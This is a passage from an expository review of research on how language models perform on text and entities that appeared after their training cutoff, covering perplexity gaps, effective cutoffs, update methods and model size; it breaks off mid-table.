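Replacing an entity's name with "the entity" raises T5's log perplexity by 0.37 nats for entities from before the cutoff and 0.32 for newer ones. The increases are 0.37 and 0.31 for BART, and 0.62 and 0.50 for GPT-Neo. The models have almost certainly never read about the newer entities, yet the increase for those is more than 80% of the increase for the older ones. Most of it therefore can't come from losing stored facts about the entity. It may come from losing the words inside the name, such as "Hurricane" or "Tour de France", or "the entity" may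 be an odd phrase that makes any sentence harder to predict.

Supplying the entity's definition gives a second estimate of the entity's share. The definition helps most when the entity is new, but it closes only 37% of the gap in T5, 29% in BART and 14% in GPT-Neo. These figures are probably underestimates, because one sentence can't supply everything a model would have learned from hundreds of articles. The two methods give very different estimates for GPT-Neo, where removing the name closes about two thirds of the gap and supplying the definition closes about one seventh.

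The random definitions cast doubt on the first method. They keep the name and add nothing relevant, yet they narrow the gap in all three models, by more than half as much as removing the name does. Some of the narrowing that seems due to removing the entity may therefore just be a side effect of disturbing the input.

Splitting the newer entities by year makes the picture less tidy. Each gap here is relative to 2017–2019:

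| Model | 2020, original | 2020, name replaced | 2021, original | 2021, name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| BART | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

For T5, nearly all of the 2020 gap remains without the name, but almost none of the 2021 gap does. For GPT-Neo, more of the gap remains in 2021 than in 2020. The test half contains only 80 entities from 2021, so I would not draw strong conclusions from any single result.

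The result on the development half is even odder. T5 shows almost no gap there with the names present, but replacing them creates a gap of 0.1 to 0.2 nats, so the unfamiliar names helped T5 more than the familiar ones did.

### What the replacement leaves in the sentence

Onoe and colleagues warn that replacing an entity's name with "the entity" also changes the style of the sentence, so a higher perplexity does not conclusively prove that the model needed knowledge of the entity.

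The rest of the sentence can also reveal the entity. One test sentence blanks out the number of parameters in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, but later mentions training on "a dataset of 8 million web pages". A model trained on text about GPT-2 might identify it from that detail alone. The gap that remains after the replacement can therefore still reflect what the model learned about the entity in training. This would also help explain why so much more of the gap remains in T5 and BART, which can use the words after the blank, than in GPT-Neo, which can't.

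Other new names stay in the sentence too. An article about one COVID-19 vaccine is likely to mention others, and about 35% of the hidden noun phrases are proper nouns. All of this makes the surrounding text look more important than it is, while the side effect of disturbing the input makes it look less important. The calculation supports both explanations contributing to the gap, but it doesn't establish how much each contributes.

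### Which entities get into the comparison

The old and new groups also contain different kinds of entity, and some kinds may be harder to predict regardless of the model's cutoff. Storms, fires, diseases and other natural risks make up 15% of the entities from 2020, compared with 3% to 6% in the three years before. The share of sports entities falls to 12% in 2020 and rises to 27% in 2021, while the share of businesses falls from 15% in 2017 to 3% in 2021.

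The newest entities in the set also lean towards things that were famous at once, such as Hurricane Ida. To be included, an entity from 2021 needed a Wikipedia article of at least 500 words by September of that year, whereas one from 2017 had four years to get one. The set therefore excludes entities such as a 2021 start-up that nobody wrote about until 2024.

Leaving out people probably matters more. "Hurricane Ida" contains the word "hurricane", but a new prime minister's name doesn't indicate the office. If much of a name's usefulness to a model comes from the words in it, the entity's share of the gap could be larger in a dataset that includes people.

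Some entities are new mainly in name. Two old companies merged in 2020 to form Raytheon Technologies, and the site of a monument finished in the 1960s has been called Gateway Arch National Park since 2018. It is hard to say whether a model has "seen" such an entity. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that a model can answer a question correctly when it uses one name for an entity and incorrectly when it uses another. The 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, for instance, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of pairs.

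The dataset dates entities, not sentences. All its sentences come from the September 2021 version of Wikipedia, so an article about an older entity can report recent news. In one sentence about Austin FC, a football club dated to 2018, the hidden words are about its newly built stadium, which opened in 2021. T5 could not have read about the opening, but the sentence counts towards the "seen" group. Cases like this make the measured gap too small.

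### Names that split into several tokens

Tokenizers tend to split unfamiliar names into more pieces than common words, and this splitting might add to the gap even when the model has processed some text about the entity.

The best evidence suggests that the number of tokens in a name is a minor factor. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can rebuild a whole name from its internal representation at the name's last token. They inserted that representation into a fresh run, together with a learned signal that prompts the model to write out the name. The best models rebuilt up to 65% of names exactly. When the researchers sorted the names by token count and by frequency in The Pile, frequency mattered more. The two are correlated because tokenizers keep frequent words whole, so this comparison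 can't fully separate their effects.

With the text available, the models also did well on names they could not rebuild from memory. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 64% without the sentence containing the name and 93% with it. It scored only 19% on random runs of three tokens, even with the text available. Models seem to process a name as a unit whether or not they have memorized it.

The most fragmented new words are the hardest for models to predict but not the hardest to understand. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds: words for new concepts, such as "long covid", blends of existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and old words with new meanings. Words for new concepts were split into the shortest pieces, averaging 2.36 characters per token against 2.98 and 3.24 for the others, and had the highest perplexity. Yet models defined and translated them correctly more often than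 the other two. A string of unfamiliar pieces doesn't mislead a model into a literal reading, as blends and reused words do.

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect with names in Arabic. Models were better at recognising entities, and at finding them in a passage to answer a question, when the tokenizer split the name into several tokens. A name that is also an ordinary word often gets a single token, which appears in the training data mostly in its ordinary sense. The effect may be weaker in English, which marks names with capital letters while Arabic does not, but names like "Grace" and "Threads" carry the same risk.

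Splitting could therefore raise the surprise of a new name itself, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gap in *Entity Cloze By Date*, which scores only the words after the name.

### Two models on the same months of text

Comparing two models on identical text avoids the problem of mismatched entities. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this with text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023. It uses each model as a file compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. The compressed size is almost exactly the model's total surprisal in bits. The score is that size as a percentage of the original size, so lower is better, and a score of 7.5% is 0.6 bits per byte.

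The most useful comparison is between Meta's LLaMA, trained mostly on web crawls from 2017 to 2020, and Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022. The two performed similarly on BBC news articles from up to January 2020. On later articles, LLaMA deteriorated quickly, while Llama 2 held steady until its own cutoff and then deteriorated too. Both models were tested on the same articles, so the articles' difficulty can't explain why LLaMA deteriorated earlier.

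On Wikipedia they also diverged after 2020, but more gradually. Li, Guo and colleagues followed the same 500 articles throughout, using the latest version for each month, so none of the articles were about new subjects. A model can evidently do worse on later text even when the text isn't about a new entity, although the updates may mention new ones. Some of the decline may also come from the models having less memorised text to rely on, since the older versions of the articles are closer to what they trained on.

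The results differ by type of text. These are the scores of the versions with 7 billion weights, in percent:

| Text | LLaMA, 2017–2022 | LLaMA, 2023 | Llama 2, 2017–2022 | Llama 2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7.42 | 7.75 | 7.32 | 7.54 |
| BBC news | 8.13 | 8.53 | 7.75 | 8.11 |
| Program code | 4.16 | 4.45 | 4.32 | 4.46 |
| Scientific papers | 9.28 | 9.19 | 9.21 | 9.09 |

LLaMA's score on code worsened by 7% in 2023 and Llama 2's by 3%. On news, both worsened by about 5%, but some of that decline is unrelated to training data, because gzip, an ordinary compression program with no factual knowledge, also did about 2% worse on 2023 news. Gzip did slightly better on Wikipedia and code in 2023, so the models' decline there is more clearly due to the models than to the text.

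Neither model got worse on scientific papers. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that academic style changes little, which would favour the drift explanation. But they also removed the author names and reference lists from the papers, which took out many of the new names. A stable score also doesn't prove that training on old text has no effect on performance on scientific writing, since the outdated model in *Mind the Gap* did worse than its control model on scientific abstracts.

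Comparing LLaMA with Llama 2, or with any other control model, can't separate the effect of new entities from the effect of newer prose, and Llama 2 may be the better model in other ways too. LLaMA's cutoff is also an estimate, because about 18% of its training text, including its copy of Wikipedia, came from outside the web crawls with known dates.

### A test with matched models

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need models that differ only in whether they have read about particular entities. Three models of the same design would do. The first trains on text up to the cutoff. The second also trains on text from the following year, but without any document that mentions the chosen entities. The third trains on the following year's text with those documents included. All three train on the same number of tokens, and all three predict the same unseen sentences about the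 entities. If $L$ is the average surprise on those sentences, then

$$L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{third}} = (L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{second}}) + (L_{\text{second}} - L_{\text{third}})$$

The left side is the whole gap. The first bracket is the part that can be closed with recent text that doesn't mention the entities, and the second is the part that can be closed only with text about them. With made-up losses of 3.20, 3.12 and 3.00 nats, the gap would be 0.20 nats, of which 0.08 would belong to the surrounding text and 0.12 to the entities.

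No published study seems to have done all of this. Several have used models with matching designs but different training data. Yan and colleagues trained twelve yearly models with the same architecture on about 100 billion tokens each, and found that perplexity on news headlines about companies starts to rise at each model's cutoff. Consecutive models differ by a whole year of text, so the rise combines the effects of new companies, new events at old companies and new phrasing.

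Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went much further back in *Introducing talkie*, training a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931 and a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on web text. The older model did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors in the old text and a different mix of subjects contribute to the remaining half, so it may not measure drift alone. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones.

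*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the most closely matched comparison so far, using pairs of models trained to study memorisation. The models in each pair have the same architecture, with up to 8 billion weights, and nearly the same training text, with up to 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was also trained on inserted passages, including Wikipedia text about events after the main collection's cutoff and biographies of invented people. Each passage was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

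*Hubble* randomly chooses which passages from a single pool a model trains on, which removes the selection effects in *Entity Cloze By Date*. An earlier test of whether a model had trained on a given text compared Wikipedia articles from before and after the cutoff. Other researchers then showed that clues to the date were enough to tell the two groups apart, so success on the test proved little about the model's training.

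For the model with 8 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably improve its predictions of that passage. The same number of copies had less effect when the training data contained five times as much other text. After 16 copies of a biography, the model could pick out a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name.

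These results measure memory of the inserted passages more than knowledge that would help with a different article about the same event. When Wei and colleagues inserted many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, the larger model did better when given only the name, at high repetition counts. This is closer to what the matched test requires, but the people are invented, so nobody else has written about them.

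A version for real entities would insert some articles about each event and score the models on other articles about it. It would work best for events of moderate size, such as a storm or a product launch. Excluding every document that mentions COVID-19 from the text of 2020 would also remove much of the year's ordinary writing, so the second model would no longer be a fair test of drift.

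## Whether more recent training data closes the gap

Training on newer text narrows the gap, but a late stated cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows much about the months before it, because web crawls contain a lot of old text and people have had less time to write about recent events. Even a model that has learned about a recent change may give the older answer by default. Updating an existing model on newer text works to some extent, but it makes the model forget some of what it knew.

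### Effective cutoffs

A model's *effective cutoff* for a source or subject is the date up to which the model's behaviour shows knowledge of it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and measured it for Wikipedia. The researchers downloaded monthly versions of nearly 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.

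Editors constantly change Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on the versions from March 2020 should predict those versions better than earlier or later ones. Cheng and colleagues took the month whose versions had the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The method gave the expected result for Pythia and GPT-Neo. Their training text, The Pile, contains its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and perplexity is lowest in exactly that month. For newer models, the effective cutoff was years earlier than the data would suggest:

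| Model | Newest web crawl in its training text | Its copy of Wikipedia | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | February 2023 | none | about January 2020 |
| OLMo | June 2023 | March 2023 | early 2020 |
| RedPajama | January 2023 | March 2023 | mid-2019 |

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training text for copies of the same articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the copies were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from web crawls, because other websites copy Wikipedia articles and leave the copies online for years. A crawl from 2023 therefore contains many article versions from 2019 or earlier. Falcon-RW's developers left out Wikipedia's own site, but their training text still contained copies of its articles from other sites.

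Developers usually try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many. Cheng and colleagues found copies of the same article that differed only in spaces or citation numbers. In RedPajama, old versions of an article often appear several times, while the March 2023 version usually appears once. Deduplication can also remove the wrong copies. For one version of Pythia, it removed the extra copies of the March 2020 articles from the training data, and the model's effective cutoff moved earlier.

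This method measures which wording a model predicts best, not the latest fact it knows. The RedPajama model also trained on the March 2023 articles, so it may know many facts from after mid-2019. The minimum is broad for most of the newer models, so giving a single month overstates the precision.

Old copies of articles matter most for entities that already existed and have changed, such as a football club with a new manager. An article about a 2022 hurricane has no copies from 2019 that could outnumber the current ones. For new entities, the bigger problem is probably that few documents about them exist.

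### Why the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered

People keep writing about an event for years. A major storm appears first in news reports, and later in an encyclopedia article, insurance disputes, scientific papers, and comparisons with other storms. Training data collected a month after the storm contains only the first reports, while data collected three years later may contain a hundred times as much text about it.

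Kandpal and colleagues found that recall improves with the number of relevant documents. An entity that appeared in the last months before the cutoff may therefore be nearly as unfamiliar to a model as one that appeared after it. This would explain why developers sometimes give a "reliable" date several months before the end of the training data, as Anthropic does for Claude Haiku 4.5.

It would also explain a result from TiC-LM, a benchmark built from monthly web crawls. Scores on Wikipedia text from a given month sometimes peaked years after the matching crawl. If each crawl fully covered its own month, one would expect scores to peak at the matching crawl.

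### Questions about dated news

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* to find where a model's knowledge of the news ends. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to write about 8,400 questions about them. They kept the 1,713 questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, or about seven for each week. One example is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

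The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. Another language model then compares each answer with the correct one and scores it 0, 1 or 2. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two people. Finally, an algorithm searches the scores in date order for points where the average changes abruptly, and it can find several in a single model's scores.

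The average for Grok 4, a model from xAI, stayed near 1.7 until it fell in late 2024, close to the model's stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model mainly on text up to early 2023 and then added a limited amount of newer text.

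Refusals make this hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of questions before the first break, 46.8% between the two breaks, and 95.1% after the second. If every refusal scored 0, the average score on the questions that it did answer can be calculated by dividing the overall average by the share of questions answered:

| Model and period | Average score | Refused | Average score when answering |
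|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, later | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, later | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

By this calculation, Claude Sonnet 4's answers were as good after February 2023 as before, and the whole drop came from more refusals. The model may have known less about this period and declined the questions it would have got wrong, or its later training may have made it more cautious about recent events, even those it knew about. The scores fit both explanations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a clearer case, because its answers became much worse. Its break also came ten months before July 2024, the stated cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for it.

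Twelve of the 35 models, from nine developers, have their first break in February 2023. It seems unlikely that all nine developers ended a phase of training in that month. Perhaps the questions become harder at that point, or the developers use public collections of text with the same weakness. Harder questions can't explain everything, though, because Grok 3 and Grok 4 show no break until late 2024.

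The last break is therefore better evidence of a model's effective cutoff than the first. It falls in the same month as the stated cutoff for GPT-4o and three months before the stated cutoff for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### A gradual decline on medical guidelines

In some subjects, there may be no break. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on treatment guidelines, which medical societies revise every few years. It turns 721 differences between old and new versions of the same guidelines into multiple-choice questions. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong ones and "I don't know".

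GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, the figures were 54% and 27%. When Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy declined roughly linearly from the oldest to the most recent, without a sharp drop at any model's cutoff.

They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer papers have cited them. This thin coverage would explain why accuracy already declines well before the cutoff. Another probable reason accuracy doesn't drop at the cutoff is that guidelines usually follow clinical trial results by a year or more, so the training text may describe a new treatment that no society had yet recommended. A model can also pick the option that sounds most modern.

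Guan and colleagues also asked models what the older guideline, identified by its year, had recommended. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on these questions as on questions about the current recommendations. So in medicine, models often fail to give an old answer even when the question calls for it. However, many of the "current" guidelines in this test are at least ten years old, so people have had plenty of time to write about them.

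### Which year a model treats as current

The verb tenses that a model predicts give another estimate of where its training text ends. A model should predict "was" or "were" after "In 1960 there", and "will" or "is" when the year is one it treats as the future. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* uses as its estimate the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms. Across 13 base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions, this estimate differed from the end of the training text by 0.85 years on average.

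For the same models, the method from *Dated Data* gave dates that differed by 2.71 years on average. The verb-tense study presents tense as the better way to estimate the cutoff, which is true if the aim is to find where the training text ends. But *Dated Data* was meant to measure how up to date a model is on a particular source, which can differ from the cutoff. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, whose training text ends in December 2023, verb tense gives 2024, while perplexity is lowest on Wikipedia articles from September 2018. The model could well have learned its use of tense from recent text and its knowledge of Wikipedia from older versions of the articles.

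The verb tense a model uses for a given year is probably a good guide to how recent its training data is, because older text hardly interferes with it. People writing in 2015 had little reason to write "In 2022 there were", so even a modest amount of text from 2023 can teach the model to use the past tense for 2022. Older text interferes more with facts about who holds a title, because it names former holders as the current ones.

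The study tested this with 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the most recent Winter Olympics. The base OLMo 2 models gave the answer that was right in 2023 for only 4% of prompts. For 81%, they gave a real but older answer, and for the remaining 15% an invalid one. Ambiguity about the date of the text also contributes to these results. A sentence that begins "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in the city of" could come from a page written in 2011, when "Vancouver" was the right continuation, so it is reasonable for a model trained on two decades of web pages to spread its probability over several cities.

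After training to follow instructions, the models gave the current answer for 25% of prompts and refused to answer 54%. They also reliably gave 2023 when asked directly for the year, but they had learned this from the instruction data. When the researchers moved all the years in that data forward by 200, a model trained on it gave the year as 2223. A model's answer about its own date is therefore poor evidence of what its training data contains. Pęzik and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the break in its scores.

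### New facts that models know but do not give by default

A reform in Vietnam allows a cleaner test of the same problem. On 1 July 2025, the country cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished its districts and merged most of its wards, the smallest administrative units. Official tables list what each old unit became, so the right answers are clear. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) gave 67 models the old addresses of various places and asked which province each place belongs to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if, when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, it gave the new province for at least half of the places.

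At least 20 models had learned about the reform. But when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of these 20 named only the new province for at most 11% of places. GPT-5.5 always named the old one. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer did best, naming only the new province for 51% to 55% of places.

When Phan and Nguyen added only "as of" and a recent month to the question, models often gave the new province, and six did so every time. The date doesn't mention any change, and adding it hardly helped models that had failed a test of whether they knew about the reform. The models that did improve must therefore already have had the new map in their weights.

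These figures make the models look somewhat more outdated than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and then mentioned the change, and such answers do not count as giving the new province alone. A question that names an abolished district can also be read as a question about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly put the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

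Many products put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's question. With the date there but without reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

The reform also shows how thin coverage can be. Many articles report the province mergers, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 could name the successor of every province that had been merged into another. But even when the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right new ward for only 65% of places and GPT-6 for only 40%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash named the right one for at most 4%. There are thousands of wards, and probably few pages about most of them.

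This tendency to give older answers would show up in perplexity even though the model has learned the newer ones. If nothing earlier in a text indicates that it is recent, such a model gives the new province a low probability, almost as if its training data had never mentioned the reform. More recent training data can therefore add the facts without fully closing the gap.

### Updating a model on a stream of news

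Training a new model on newer text is expensive, so researchers have also tried to update existing ones. In 2021, *Mind the Gap* updated its outdated news model during testing, taking the test articles in date order. The model was scored on its predictions for each piece of text, then trained on that piece before moving to the next.

On the 287 emerging new words, these updates lowered perplexity from 110 to 66, or by 0.51 nats per word. Such a large improvement makes sense for news, where a name that is new on Monday often appears in many more articles that week. But 66 is still three times the model's perplexity on all words.

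Updating on a stream also has a built-in delay. The model can learn a new name only after failing to predict it at least once, and a single article gives it little to learn from. Its weights must keep changing, which is impractical for a product that has to behave the same way from day to day.

### Monthly updates over eleven years

Li and colleagues tested updates on a much larger scale in TiC-LM, using 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained first on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on the later months in order, with the remaining tokens split equally among them. They compared these models with seven they trained from scratch, whose cutoffs are one and a half to two years apart.

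A model trained only on each new month of web pages did well on that month but forgot older pages within a few years. Lowering the learning rate from month to month reduced this forgetting. Replay, which mixes older text into the new, reduced it much more. Penalties that keep the weights close to their previous values did not help enough.

Replay worked better when half of the tokens came from the current month and the other half were spread evenly over all earlier months than when every month so far got an equal share. With equal shares, only 1% of the training text is new by the hundredth month, and the model learns too little from it.

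With half replay and a falling learning rate, the updated model nearly matched the series of retrained models on general web text while using 2.6 times less computation. It used 440 billion tokens, compared with 1.16 trillion for the seven retrained models combined. But the last of the seven, trained on text up to July 2024, used only 220 billion. A developer who needs one current model in July 2024, and has none to start from, would therefore do better to train it from scratch. Monthly updates save computation for a developer who wants a reasonably current model throughout the eleven years.

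The retrained models are also fairly easy to beat, because each remained the comparison until its successor was ready, by which time it could be up to two years out of date.

Replaying older text during training improved results on mathematics and on the documentation of NumPy, which changes slowly. It made results worse on the documentation of PyTorch and on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, where older text is often out of date. No single proportion of old and new text is therefore best for every kind of entity. Older text contains nothing useful about a product released last month, and every replayed token takes the place of one that might mention it.

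### Continued pretraining of released models

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied models that people actually use. They took six open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion weights, and continued their pretraining on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about news from before and after the cutoff.

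Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff. On a score from 0 to 1, the average gain across all six was 0.043, and the largest was 0.09, for OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. The models also improved on events from before the cutoff, by 0.027 on average. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the new crawls, which repeated a lot of old text because only 30% to 40% of their web addresses had not been crawled before.

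This overlap makes it hard to tell how much the models learned about new events. The change in the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six models, depends strongly on the type of question:

| Question type | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | +5.4 points | +4.6 points |
| Multiple choice | +0.5 points | +4.1 points |

The true-or-false results show no sign that the models learned more about new events than old ones. Training may have mainly changed how they handle this type of question. On multiple-choice questions, the models improved almost entirely on newer events, as one would expect if they had learned some of the news.

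Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after their last crawl. The models can't have been trained on pages about these events, yet five of the six improved on these questions too, by 0.028 on average. The researchers take this as evidence that the models hadn't just memorised pages. But it also suggests that a good part of the 0.043 improvement didn't come from learning about particular events.

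The averages combine many changes in both directions. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, the larger OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 25.3% of all questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Öncel and colleagues estimate that, across all their training runs, a model loses about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one it gains. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because guessing alone gets half of the true-or-false questions right.

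Every model's average score on thirteen standard tests of general skills stayed within 0.01 of the original. This is better than ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of documents usually achieves, probably because the new web pages resemble the original training text.

More text of the same kind brought little further improvement. A larger, lower-quality selection of 40 billion tokens made no difference for two of the three models tested with it. Training Gemma 3 seven times on the smaller selection was no better than training it once. In the two models whose progress the researchers tracked, scores stopped rising after the first third of training.

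Models already trained on a lot of text for their size tended to gain less. The 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, which had been trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, became slightly worse on new events. Six models are too few to establish the pattern, and the model families differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, developers will find it harder to update the small, heavily trained models that many people run on their own computers.

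## Whether larger models close the gap

Larger models predict text from after their training cutoff better than smaller models do. But they usually improve at least as much on older text, so the gap between old and new text stays about the same or widens. They also recall far more about old events but hardly any more about new ones, except when a question can be answered partly by guessing.

### Three meanings of closing the gap

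When people say that a larger model closes the gap, they can mean any of three things:

- It predicts post-cutoff text better than a smaller model with the same cutoff.
- It loses less than a smaller model does by being out of date.
- It can answer questions about entities that appeared after its cutoff.

A larger model can predict new text better than a smaller one without closing the gap between old and new text. In a made-up example, a small model has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token on old text and 3.2 on new text, while a large model has 2.5 and 2.7. On the new text, the large model's perplexity is about 15 and the small model's is about 25. The large model even predicts new text better than the small one predicts old text, but both have a gap of 0.2 nats.

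For the second meaning, excess loss is a better measure than the drop from a model's own score on older text, because larger models memorize more of the exact wording of their training data.

### Excess loss in small models

*Mind the Gap* also tested a second outdated model with 448 million weights, about 60% more than the first. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but it fell behind over 2018 and 2019 at about the same rate as the smaller one, with no statistically significant difference. By late 2019, the small control model, which was trained on recent articles, predicted both news collections better than the larger outdated model.

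Being out of date had made the smaller model 6.3% worse on the first collection and 16.0% worse on the second, so the extra weights helped about as much as recent text on the first and much less on the second. The researchers did not train a control model with 448 million weights, so they could not measure how much being out of date hurt the larger model.

TiC-LM does have that comparison. Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on the same number of tokens, and compared each with a July 2024 model of its own size. The table gives the excess loss on later months, in nats per token, for models updated monthly with a plain learning-rate schedule and for the series retrained from scratch:

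| Text | Updated, 1 billion | Updated, 3 billion | Retrained, 1 billion | Retrained, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in general | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| News sites | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| Wikipedia | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.066 |

The larger model has the higher excess loss in every row. On general web pages, the same is true of all eleven training methods that Li and colleagues tried at both sizes. The differences are tiny (an excess loss of 0.161 nats raises perplexity by 17.5%, and one of 0.154 nats raises it by 16.7%), but none of them shows the gap shrinking with model size.

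Excess loss can rise with size only if the up-to-date model improves more than the outdated one, so the larger model must have gained more from training on the recent pages. It also retained old text better. With the plain schedule, its excess loss on earlier months was 0.072 nats, compared with 0.079 for the smaller model.

### Models with up to 70 billion weights

The compression test by Li, Guo and colleagues covers larger models, but compares each with its own score on older text. These are the results for Llama 2, as compressed size in percent, where lower is better:

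| Weights | Wikipedia, 2017–2022 | Wikipedia, 2023 | BBC news, 2017–2022 | BBC news, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7.32 | 7.54 | 7.75 | 8.11 |
| 13 billion | 6.29 | 6.66 | 7.47 | 7.89 |
| 70 billion | 3.37 | 4.00 | 6.66 | 7.37 |

The largest model is the best in every column, including both for 2023. It needed 9% less space than the smallest for the 2023 news and 14% less for the older news, so the gap on news roughly doubled, from 0.36 points for the smallest model to 0.71 for the largest. The first LLaMA models show the same pattern, with a gap on news of 0.40 points at 7 billion weights and 0.75 at 65 billion.

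I would not draw strong conclusions from the Wikipedia columns. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion weights more than halved the compressed size of the older versions, to about 0.27 bits per byte, while news improved far less. This is probably because the largest model had memorised much of these 500 articles, so its compression worsened more when editors changed them. Old news articles may also be in the training text, so memorisation could explain some of the widening gap on news too.

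Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, seems to be the largest model for which anyone has published likelihoods on text from before and after the cutoff. Companies generally don't give researchers the token probabilities needed to test closed models this way. The test is now possible on much larger open models, such as Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The best-controlled experiments use far smaller models. In 2026, Thomas and colleagues still used models with 411 million weights, presumably because they had to train one for every year of three collections.

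### Whether larger models go out of date faster

Two studies conclude that larger or stronger models suffer more from the passage of time, and both results need some care.

Longpre and colleagues repeated their experiment on the age of web text with models of 20 million weights. Each year between the web text and the test examples lowered these models' performance by 0.08 points on average, compared with 0.41 points for the models with 1.5 billion weights. The larger models lost more on four of the five tasks. The small models lost more on the fifth, which involved political affiliation on Twitter (0.50 points against 0.28).

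They suggest that small models lack the capacity to pick up subtle features of a period. Another result from the same experiment fits this explanation. When the fine-tuning examples were a year too old or too new, both sizes lost a similar amount, 2.4 points for the small models and 2.8 for the large ones. So the small models were affected by changes over time, but they had probably kept so little from their web text that its age hardly mattered. The experiment can't show whether sensitivity keeps rising in larger models, because it tested only two sizes, one of them far too small to be useful.

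Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, fitted a line to each open model's prediction loss per character over time. On Wikipedia text, the correlation between a model's size and how steeply its performance declined was 0.504. Size had a smaller effect on BBC news.

Model size mattered more on the Wikipedia texts than on the BBC articles, which is the opposite of what we would expect if new events were the cause. In a sample of the texts, GPT-4o classified 92% of the BBC articles as recent and 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical. Memorised Wikipedia text could again explain why size mattered more there.

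Zhu and colleagues also gave models forecasting questions, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall in on a certain date. They report that newer and stronger models lose more accuracy after release. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the loss:

| Model | Accuracy before release | July and August 2024 | Loss in accuracy | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
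| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 47% |
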